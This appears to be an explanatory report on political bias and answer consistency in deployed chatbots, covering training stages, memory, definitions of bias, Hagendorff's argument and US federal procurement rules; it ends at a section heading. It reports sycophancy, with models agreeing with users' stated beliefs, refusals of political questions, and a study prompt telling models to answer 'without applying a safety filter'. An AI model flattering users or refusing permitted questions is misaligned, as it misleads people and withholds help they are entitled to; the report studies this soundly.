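# Political bias and answer consistency in deployed language models: the effects of user feedback, fine-tuning and content filtering

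## How a chatbot's answer to a political question is produced

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer political questions, and researchers study the answers for political bias and for consistency across users. Political bias is, roughly, a lean toward one side of politics or unequal help for opposing sides. Consistency across users means giving the same substantive answer to the same question whoever asks it. A chatbot that gave every user the same slanted answer would be consistent but biased, while one that agreed with each user would be inconsistent but might look balanced on average. Both properties depend on how the developer trains the underlying model and on what the developer builds around it.

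### How many people ask

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, based on a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026. ChatGPT was the most used of the three chatbots listed here, at 44% of adults, followed by Gemini at 24% and Grok at 8%. Only 13% of adults said they got news from chatbots, but 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results.

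*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the share of US adults who use chatbots for political information at 8% to 40%, depending on the question. The low figure comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of registered voters surveyed in May by the polling firm Change Research planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), roughly 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about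 politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally.

These polls differ in whether they cover one election or politics in general, and present use or future plans. Pew's question is narrow, so its 8% is best read as a minimum, which still amounts to about 20 million people. These users mostly wanted facts. According to a local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, but 40% also sought suggestions about how to choose a candidate. Use was higher among adults under 50 (11%) than among those 50 and older (4%).

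The numbers are less certain outside the United States. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of more than 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google, though the two companies measure activity differently. The figures do not measure how many of those people ask about politics.

### Contested and settled questions

Many users might ask a chatbot, "Should the minimum wage be raised?" This is a contested question, meaning a political question on which informed people disagree because of values or unsettled evidence. Both reasons apply here. A higher minimum wage benefits workers who keep their jobs and hours, but others may lose theirs. People weigh those gains and losses differently, and some object to the state setting wages at all. Economists also disagree about how many jobs, if any, an increase of a given size would eliminate.

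Supporters of the two main American parties differ on whether human activity is warming the climate, but the scientific evidence has settled the question. Disagreement between parties is therefore a poor test of whether a question is contested. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, also separated contested issues from settled ones when choosing topics for an experiment on six AI systems. The experiment used abortion and Catalan independence as contested issues, climate change as an issue with ample scientific evidence, and Nazism as a morally settled one.

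What makes a good answer depends on whether the question has a right answer or is a matter of opinion. An even survey of opposing views suits a question about whether to raise the minimum wage, but would mislead on the cause of global warming. Many questions mix the two kinds. "Does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" sounds like a factual question, but the evidence depends on the size of the increase and the local labour market, and the word "destroy" already leans one way. As Timoneda observes, anyone who writes rules for a model's political answers must decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Two people with different politics could sort them differently in good faith.

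### From text prediction to an assistant

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights in stages.

Pre-training comes first. The model processes an enormous collection of text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens, training adjusts θ to make this sum as small as possible:

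L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is a penalty for a poor prediction. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01. The formula does not measure truth, fairness or balance.

This stage produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given "Should the minimum wage be raised?", it might carry on with an opinion column, a student's essay or the next question on an exam paper. In Timoneda's simpler example, a model at this stage is likely to follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" The base model can already have a political lean. If most passages about the minimum wage in the training text support raising it, the model is more likely to produce continuations that support raising it.

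To turn the base model into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means they train it further on chosen material and so change its weights again. They start with examples that each pair a prompt with a good response. Humans or existing models write these responses, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post on how the company trains and updates ChatGPT. This stage needs little data. Timoneda cites research in which models trained on about 13,000 pairs, and in one case only 1,000, learned to follow instructions that the examples did not contain. The examples can therefore affect the model's answer about the minimum wage without mentioning it. If they show an assistant setting out the main arguments on each side of a dispute over gun laws, the model may use the same format for the minimum wage.

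The next stage is preference tuning. In the standard version, the model writes several answers to one prompt (between four and nine in Timoneda's account), and human annotators rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A variant called direct preference optimization trains the main model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers of leading models also use other language models to supply some of the judgments.

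OpenAI describes using a mixture of reward signals that measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

Suppose annotators compare three answers on the minimum wage, one in favour of raising it, one against, and one that presents both cases without taking a side. If they usually rank the neutral answer highest, the model becomes less likely to take sides, probably on other political questions too. If they usually rank the answer they agree with highest, the model's answers shift toward their political views. Written guidance for annotators reduces the influence of personal taste but doesn't remove it, since, as Timoneda notes, the guidance itself contains many judgment calls about values.

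### What the developer builds around the model

People do not use a bare model. They use a deployed system, which is the trained model together with its system prompt, memory, search tools and filters. When someone types the question about the minimum wage, the system assembles a longer text around it. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, goes in before every conversation and may contain a rule for political topics, for instance to present the main positions fairly. Notes from the user's past chats may follow, along with any web pages that a search tool has fetched. The model then generates an answer from the whole of this text:

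answer ~ p_θ(answer | system prompt, memory, search results, conversation)

Training changes the weights, θ, while everything to the right of the bar affects only the current answer.

Answers also vary by chance, because a chatbot normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The same weights and the same text can therefore yield different answers. CITP writes that ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. Two people who ask about the minimum wage will get different answers even if the system has no information about either of them, so anyone who measures consistency has to allow for random variation.

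According to CITP, ChatGPT's memory system condenses earlier conversations and uses them to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. A café owner who once wanted help with payroll might get an answer on the minimum wage that focuses on labour costs, while a warehouse worker who had asked about budgeting might get one that focuses on rent. The answers could differ in this way without either containing a false statement. CITP notes that even with memory turned off, the model can often still receive the user's full name, general location and usage data.

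Content classifiers are models, separate from the main one, that label text as allowed or disallowed. One may block a request before the main model receives it, and another may block an answer before the user can read it. A plain question about the minimum wage should pass both, but the same question might not if it also contained abuse of immigrant workers.

| Component | What it changes | Whose answers it affects |
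|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning | The model's weights | Everyone's, once the developer releases the new model |
| System prompt | The instructions before each conversation | Everyone's, as soon as the developer edits it |
| Memory and other personal context | The text that accompanies one user's question | That user's only |
| Content classifier | Whether a question or an answer gets through | Those of anyone whose text it flags |

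Developers can also change some layers faster than others. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

### Two routes from users to answers

Users influence these systems in two ways, and the effects reach different people.

ChatGPT lets people mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these ratings as a reward signal in training. If a user gives a thumbs-down to an answer on the minimum wage, the rating joins a large pool and does not change the weights behind the next reply. Any effect comes with a later model and applies to everyone, including people who would have rated the answer the other way. Ratings also help OpenAI decide which model to release. Before a launch, it gives a candidate model to a small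 number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

A user's earlier chats can also affect later answers through personal context, without any training. For example, if a café owner has mentioned the café in earlier chats, that can change the chatbot's next answer to the owner, but not its answers to other users. The owner may not notice the influence, because the answer doesn't have to mention the café.

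The two routes interact, because training determines how strongly a model reacts to personal context. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and Timoneda describes how models trained on these preferences learn to agree with users' stated beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. Ratings from millions of other people can therefore make a model more likely to use the café owner's occupation, stored in memory, to give answers that café owners tend to like. OpenAI has reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

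### Why outsiders usually cannot trace an answer to its source

A chatbot may decline to say whether the minimum wage should go up because annotators rewarded reticence, because the example answers modelled it, or because the system prompt requires it. The response could be worded identically in each case. Timoneda writes that developers disclose only part of how they build their systems, so an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

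Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. Language made a large difference, but the gap alone does not show whether a filter, an instruction or the model's training caused it.

Researchers can isolate some layers. Many send questions through an API, a programming interface that gives access to a model without most of the consumer product. CITP criticises audits of political content that rely on this method because they miss the system-level instructions, tools and personalization that ordinary users get. Running the same questions through the API and the app would show the overall effect of the product layer, but not which part of it caused the difference. CITP's own audit ran inside real users' accounts with memory switched on and off, which isolated the effect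 of memory while leaving the other layers in place. Developers can edit a system prompt or replace a model between tests, which complicates all such comparisons.

Separating the effects of the training stages is even harder, because it requires copies of the model from before and after each stage. Some developers of open models publish these copies, but for the most widely used chatbots, only the company that built the system can make the comparison.

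## What counts as political bias

Tracing a biased answer to its source requires a definition of bias. Researchers and the US government use at least five, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A headline that a chatbot "leans left" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the testers used.

### Five definitions

One definition measures how far a model's average position lies from a political midpoint. Testers ask n questions and give each answer a stance score s, from −1 for a fully left-wing position to +1 for a fully right-wing one. The bias is the average:

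B = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ

A model's political bias score depends on which questions the testers choose and which position they score as zero. Support for universal public health insurance is left of centre in the United States but close to the centre in much of Europe. A model can also average zero despite holding strong opinions, if it is far left on half the questions and equally far right on the other half.

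Another definition replaces the midpoint with the opinions of real people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from Pew Research Center survey questions. They compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread of answers from the American public, or from one group within it. Their score is

A = (1/n) Σ_q [1 − W_q / (N_q − 1)]

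Here N_q is the number of ordered answer options for question q. W_q is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement along the scale needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the public's. A perfect match scores 1, and a lower score means more bias.

Suppose 10% of people want a lower minimum wage, 30% want to keep it as it is and 60% want to raise it. A model that always answers "raise it" differs from the public by 30% of answers moved one step and 10% moved two steps, so W is 0.5 and the score is 0.75. A model that always picks the middle option, "keep it", has a W of 0.7 and a score of 0.65. By this measure, the model at the midpoint is more biased than the one that takes a side. The score also depends on which population is chosen, which could be all Americans, the voters of one party or chatbot users worldwide.

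Testers can also ignore the model's opinions and compare the help it gives to opposing sides. They send mirrored requests, such as one for an essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and one for an essay against, and score the quality h of each response. The bias is the average gap over n pairs:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(left-wing requestᵢ) − h(right-wing requestᵢ)]

A score near 0 indicates even-handedness, meaning the model gives both sides equal help, depth and framing. A model can score near 0 even if its own stated positions lean heavily one way. Good pairs of requests are hard to write, because two requests may mirror each other in wording while the evidence favours one of them.

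A fourth definition leaves the judgment to readers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked Americans of both parties to judge the slant of models' answers. In its strict form, the definition counts an answer as slanted only if the average Democrat and the average Republican both place it on the same side of neutral. It requires both parties to agree because partisans often see neutral coverage as hostile to their own side. With this approach, researchers don't have to choose a midpoint themselves. But readers may not notice when an answer omits a fact they don't know, and they may mistake an unwelcome truth for slant.

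The fifth definition comes from US government purchasing rules, which set two conditions. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and admit uncertainty where reliable evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

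### Four imaginary models

Four hypothetical models are asked only contested questions. The first refuses every political request. The second agrees with whoever is asking. The third always sets out both sides and adds nothing else. The fourth states a firm left-wing view when asked for its opinion, but helps users on both sides equally well. In this example, users' opinions match the population's and average out at the midpoint.

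| Definition | Refuses everything | Agrees with every user | Always gives both sides | Firm left-wing view, equal help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the midpoint | Not biased | Not biased | Not biased | Biased |
| Mismatch with a population | No opinions to compare | Not biased | Biased | Biased |
| Unequal treatment of mirrored requests | Not biased | Not biased | Not biased | Not biased |
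| Slant perceived by readers of both parties | Not biased | Single answers slant, but the average does not | Not biased | Biased |
| US procurement test | Neutral, but arguably fails truth-seeking | Fails truth-seeking when users are wrong | Passes | Depends on the developer's intent and disclosure |

The agreeable model does well on most rows because its slants cancel out when averaged, so consistency across users has to be tested separately. The refusing model also does well, though it is useless to anyone with a political question. A low bias score should therefore be reported with how often the model answered. Even the model that always gives both sides fails the definition based on resembling the public, because most people hold opinions.

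Which definition of political bias matters most depends on what people use the model for. No model in the table is biased in how it treats mirrored requests, which would reassure a campaign worker who wants help with a speech. It would be less reassuring to someone who asks the model with the firm view whether to support a higher minimum wage and gets the same left-wing answer as millions of other people.

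### When balance and accuracy pull apart

The verdicts change when a question has a right answer. Suppose users ask the same four models whether human activity is warming the climate. The refusing model withholds a fact. The agreeable model tells one user yes and the next user no. The model that always gives both sides presents a settled finding as an open dispute. Only the model with firm views can give everyone the right answer, provided its view matches the evidence.

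Several of the definitions would count that correct answer as bias. If testers score stances by party, accepting that humans cause warming looks left-wing, because Democrats accept it more often than Republicans do. To match public opinion, a model would have to deny the finding about as often as the public does. In a mirrored test that asks for one essay arguing that humans cause warming and another arguing that they don't, a model that added factual corrections only to the second would show unequal treatment. Readers who reject the science would probably also see slant, although requiring both parties to agree gives some protection against this.

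Testers can avoid much of the conflict between accuracy and balance by judging answers to settled questions on accuracy and testing for balance only on contested ones, such as whether a government should tax carbon. When economists disagree about a factual question, such as what a carbon tax would cost, an accurate answer includes the range of estimates and the reasons they differ.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, describes the same trade-off. A model that gave equal weight to fringe claims would look more neutral but be less honest. Hagendorff also cites research in which pushing models to be more truthful on factual questions increased their left lean, and suggests this is probably because of the scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health. If so, part of the lean measured by stance tests reflects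 accurate answers, and removing it would make the model worse.

### Must an aligned model lean left?

Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, builds a much larger claim on this point. Developers speak of "aligning" a model when they train it to behave as intended, often under the motto "helpful, honest and harmless". Hagendorff argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. The reasoning runs as follows:

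1. Alignment means training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. These goals are not neutral, because someone has to decide what counts as harm or as truth.
3. In practice, harmlessness means preventing harm, hate speech and discrimination, which are concerns that the left emphasises. Developers do not train models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, to which conservatives give more weight.
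4. Honesty means following the best evidence, and people on the right, above all the far right, more often reject expert consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines.
5. A model that meets these goals will therefore lean left, and removing the lean would make it less honest or more harmful.

Hagendorff includes helpfulness in the first premise but barely uses it in the rest of the argument. A conservative who wants a persuasive speech against a higher minimum wage deserves good help as much as a progressive who wants one in favour, so taking helpfulness seriously pushes developers toward even-handedness. Developers can also add to the list of alignment goals. Hagendorff quotes Meta's stated goal of making its Llama models able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue and presents it as being at odds with alignment, which follows only if alignment already excludes such a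 goal.

Few people would dispute that the goals contain value judgments, but these need not be partisan. For example, nearly everyone wants a chatbot to refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour, and that rule favours neither party.

The premise about harm is the easiest to dispute, because left and right often agree that harm matters but disagree about what is harmful. Opponents of abortion believe that it kills a child. Supporters of strict policing point to the victims of crime, and critics of minimum wage laws point to the workers who lose their jobs. If a developer counted all of these harms, the model's lean would be less predictable than Hagendorff expects. People also disagree about fairness, since some understand it as more equal outcomes and others as reward in proportion to effort. Hagendorff concedes that a "right-wing alignment" with broader values is conceivable, and says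 that developers simply do not consider those values at present. That explains why current models lean left, but the lean is not inevitable, because developers could choose differently.

Hagendorff also draws on psychology and political science to link left-wing politics with less harm. The cited studies associate left-wing individuals with more openness and reflective thinking, and left-led governments with lower military spending, less inequality and better public health. These are mostly correlations, as Hagendorff acknowledges, and the result depends on which outcomes are chosen. The left already wants less inequality and lower military spending, while a conservative might choose economic growth, crime or success in deterring an attack. Average traits of voters are also weak evidence of whether a particular policy is right.

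The premise about honesty is strongest on climate and vaccines, but it covers only questions that evidence can settle. Even on those questions, the evidence does not always favour the left. A model that accurately reports that nuclear power has a good safety record, or that rent control tends to reduce the supply of rental housing, will disappoint some left-wing users. Hagendorff himself writes that positions which respect scientific facts are more often "centrist or left-leaning", which leaves room for an honest model near the centre. Honesty also does not determine a stance on abortion, where much of the disagreement is moral.

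The evidence that models lean left and that alignment causes this also has weaknesses. Hagendorff reports that the lean seems to enter mainly after pre-training, when developers tune models with human or AI feedback. That would not show that every possible tuning method must produce it. Hagendorff also admits that many studies use poor methods, that some do not replicate, and that models take right-wing stances on some topics. He argues that the number of papers finding a left lean still settles the matter, but that number is weaker evidence if many of the papers use the same flawed questionnaires.

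A narrower version of the argument is sound. An honest model will score left of centre on any test that counts denying well-established science as a right-wing answer, and nobody should correct that part of the score. But this doesn't justify a political lean on the minimum wage, or writing a weaker essay for one side. Hagendorff rejects neutrality, arguing that it implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. That may be true of a model with no standards at all, but not of one that states facts plainly, refuses to produce hate speech and gives both sides of a tax debate the same quality of help.

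### The US government's test

The Trump administration starts from nearly the opposite premise, that developers have built left-wing ideology into their models at the expense of accuracy. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order mainly targets "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it calls an "existential threat to reliable AI".

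The administration cited three incidents without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another declined to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third advised a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The incidents fit different definitions of bias. The historical images were inaccurate, the selective refusal treated requests differently based only on the race named, and the answer about misgendering took an extreme stance. The administration says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but has a duty, as a buyer, not to pay for models that sacrifice truth to an agenda.

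Agency heads may therefore buy only large language models built in line with the two principles. Two details narrow the neutrality principle. It bars developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, so the ban doesn't seem to cover a lean that came from users' ratings. It also allows judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user", a condition vendors can meet by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. So a vendor could sell a model with an openly declared slant, though the separate demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" might still rule it out.

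The order also revives the problem of separating facts from values. It counts unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI concepts. Yet researchers can test whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently because of race, and a truthful model would have to report what they found. If an agency treated every mention of the subject as ideology, the neutrality principle would conflict with the truth-seeking principle, and the order does not rank the two.

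### What vendors must supply

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions to agencies for carrying out the order on December 11, 2025. OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but drops the phrase "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* observes that the guidance reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appears only in the order's title. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had described the order as mainly aimed at DEI.

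Agencies that want to buy a language model must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If an agency considers the planned use sensitive, for example because the public will use the chatbot, it can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulation, and the results of bias tests. OMB suggests pairs of prompts on political topics as one such test. Companies that resell or adapt someone else's model may have to disclose the filters, instructions or fine-tuning they added. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding trade secrets such as model weights.

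The memo sets no passing threshold, so even an agency that receives every document on the list must decide for itself how large a gap between paired answers is acceptable. The agency should also make the key requirements conditions of eligibility and payment in the contract, so that it can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the system.

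The rules took effect immediately for new solicitations. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for their own staff to report violations. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

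### How departments changed the test

Each department writes its own contract terms, and their definitions of bias differ. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting staff dated May 8, came out about two months after OMB's deadline. Under its contract clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause covers how the system behaves, whereas the executive order is concerned with what developers intended, so a contractor whose model became biased by accident would still have to fix it at no cost to the government.

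Contractors must test for ideological bias, using paired prompts where feasible. At least once a year, unless the department sets another schedule, they must also check that the system still complies. If they fail to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend use of the system, record the failure in their performance evaluation or terminate the contract. The clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which contractors run the department's national laboratories.

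The clause's broad wording raises the climate problem again, because on a literal reading, a model disfavours a viewpoint when it rejects the claim that humans have no effect on the climate. But the clause also requires factual, grounded output, which would support the model's answer. The Energy Department does not explain which requirement should prevail, so a contractor has to hope that contracting officers will not count claims the evidence has refuted as viewpoints.

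The Pentagon has been more flexible about the wording. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, wrote in a memo of October 20, 2026, that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. Tenaglia attached three templates: a form for choosing which documents to request, instructions for vendors, and contract language. Military buyers can adapt each template to the purchase and its level of risk. This flexibility suits a department that buys AI for many purposes, but two of its offices could hold the same model to different terms.

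### The GSA clause and its critics

The longest dispute has been over a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use to buy goods and services. GSA issued a first draft on March 6, 2026 and a revised one on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The first draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026).

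*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) calls GSA's neutrality rules, as written, "not feasible to implement". BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague to translate into technical measures, and that vendors cannot offer guarantees for a system whose output varies randomly. It also argued that the duty to reduce bias conflicts with a principle that seemed to forbid filtering a model's output. Many vendors build products on other companies' models, which they cannot retrain.

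BSA also objected to how GSA planned to check compliance. The government would run its own tests and could keep the methods secret unless it took action against the vendor, who might then have to pay to remove the system. BSA asked instead for "commercially reasonable efforts" and public benchmarks. Its members have a financial interest in weaker requirements, but the complaint about vagueness does not depend on that. The same model can be neutral under one of the five definitions and biased under another, so a vendor cannot aim for neutrality without knowing which one the tester will use.

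GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the data company Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors wrote that companies in their position generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. Civil liberties groups also opposed the neutrality terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles.

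Other critics consider the government's rules too weak. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) supports the aim of nonpartisan AI but objects that OMB lets vendors assess themselves. Companies can tune their models to score well on popular benchmarks, and OMB sets no minimum level of detail for the documents they submit. Major developers already had federal contracts when the memo came out, so the weaker rule for existing contracts covered some of the largest deployments. Hickok cites xAI's Grok, which federal agencies kept using after civil society groups, including Hickok's own, sent OMB examples of conspiratorial and inflammatory output.

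Hickok also complains that reports of bad answers go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. That is only partly fair, because OMB also requires agencies to set up a reporting process for their own staff. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". Hickok replied in March 2026 that the administration had not yet imposed any.

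The two sets of critics want opposite things from testing. Vendors can train their models to pass the test if the government publishes the questions, but they don't know what standard they have to meet if it keeps the questions secret. The government could ease the problem by publishing the definition of bias and the scoring rules while keeping the individual prompts private.

GSA issued its final wording at the end of September 2026, and the clause took effect on October 19. It is not yet a formal regulation. GSA used a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing rules that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a rulemaking. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that GSA planned to include the clause in a November 6 update to its main contract schedule.

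The final text drops most of the neutrality test. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors have seven days to notify the government of a change that materially increases bias. GSA capped their liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

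Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), saying they reflect how "unworkable" the requirement is technically and contractually. GSA cannot drop it entirely because the executive order still binds the agency, and contractors must still supply documents on the "unbiased AI principles" if GSA asks. A GSA spokesperson said the revisions clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological". The public will be able to comment on that term again during the formal rulemaking, for which GSA had set no dates by October.

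## Where models stand on political questions

Testers measure a chatbot's political lean either by making it choose from fixed options, as in an opinion poll, or by letting it write freely and labelling the text afterwards. Most tests of current models find that they lean left by American standards. The size of that lean depends heavily on the test, and it mostly disappears on Swiss referendums and Swedish election issues.

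### How a questionnaire becomes a score

Many studies use the Political Compass, an online quiz from 2001. It presents 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and returns two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

The site keeps its formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Each coordinate turned out to be a plain sum:

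C = c₀ + Σ_q w_q(a_q)

Here a_q is the answer to statement q, w_q(a_q) is the number of points the quiz gives that answer, and c₀ is a constant. Eighteen statements count toward the economic coordinate and 43 toward the social one. The remaining statement, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, has no effect on either. An economic statement can move the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social one.

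This formula does not tie zero to the views of an average person. The quiz's creators chose the statements and weights about 25 years ago, and some of the issues have since faded or now draw wide agreement.

### When agreement looks like a view

A questionnaire can also report a lean where there is none. Suppose a test has ten statements. On seven of them agreement counts as left-wing ("The government should raise the minimum wage"), and on three it counts as right-wing ("The government should cut taxes on companies"). Each left-wing answer scores −1 and each right-wing answer +1. A model that agrees with everything gets

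B = [7 × (−1) + 3 × (+1)] / 10 = −0.4

The model gets this moderately left-wing score without holding any view. Testers can expose the error by inverting every statement, so that the first becomes "The government should not raise the minimum wage". Agreement now counts as right-wing on seven statements and left-wing on three, so the model, which still agrees with everything, scores +0.4. A model with real opinions would reverse its answers and keep the same score.

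| Model | Original wording | Inverted wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Disagrees with everything | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Left-wing on seven issues, right-wing on three | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The Political Compass is unbalanced on its social axis, where 31 of the 43 statements point in one direction and 12 in the other. Its economic statements are evenly split, with nine each way. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked "strongly disagree" would score about zero on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half of the scale.

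A score near zero can also mislead. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored close to the centre of the compass, but its individual answers pointed left about as often as random guesses would. The model was not responding to the content of the statements, so its score is not evidence of moderate views.

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tried inversion on real models, starting with 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom on which "yes" meant more freedom. Before each question, the prompt gave sample answers to other political questions from either a left-wing or a right-wing point of view. They measured how much each model's answers differed between the two conditions, then repeated the test with inverted questions, on which "yes" meant less freedom.

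A model that had adopted the point of view in the samples should have shifted in the same political direction on both the original and the inverted questions. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models did. Most models shifted the opposite way on the inverted questions, and by more than they had on the original ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that these models' training data included similar questionnaires. Most of these models were small, and the experiment measured how far context can move a model, not its default position. Even so, the original questions alone would have given a misleading picture of how these models respond to politics.

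Some models also agree more when the prompt encourages them to. In one variation, Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), average agreement rose by 1.32 for a statement about racial superiority, 1.22 for one about the advantages of a one-party state and 1.20 for one about astrology. These statements have little in common politically, so the instruction seems to have made the models more likely to agree with whatever the prompt contained.

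### Scoring answers in the model's own words

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree" and are more likely to want an explanation, a speech or a social media post. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models writing tasks before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. A grader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each text into one of six categories: only in favour of the proposal, mostly in favour, neutral or mixed, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. The first five categories score from +2 down to −2, and a model's average score on an issue is its position on that issue.

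On a proposal to introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that only favoured it, 1 that mostly did, 25 neutral ones, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. It also refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position is

b = [11(2) + 1(1) + 25(0) + 17(−1) + 20(−2)] / 74 = −0.46

The average hides how divided the texts were.

This method also depends on the grader, which may be politically biased itself or label a one-sided text as balanced. Bruinsma and colleagues had set aside 540 texts for human coders to check but had not finished that work when they published. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) completed a human check in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, and the humans accepted 58 of 60 labels. That is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as one in ten.

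### Wording, repetition and language

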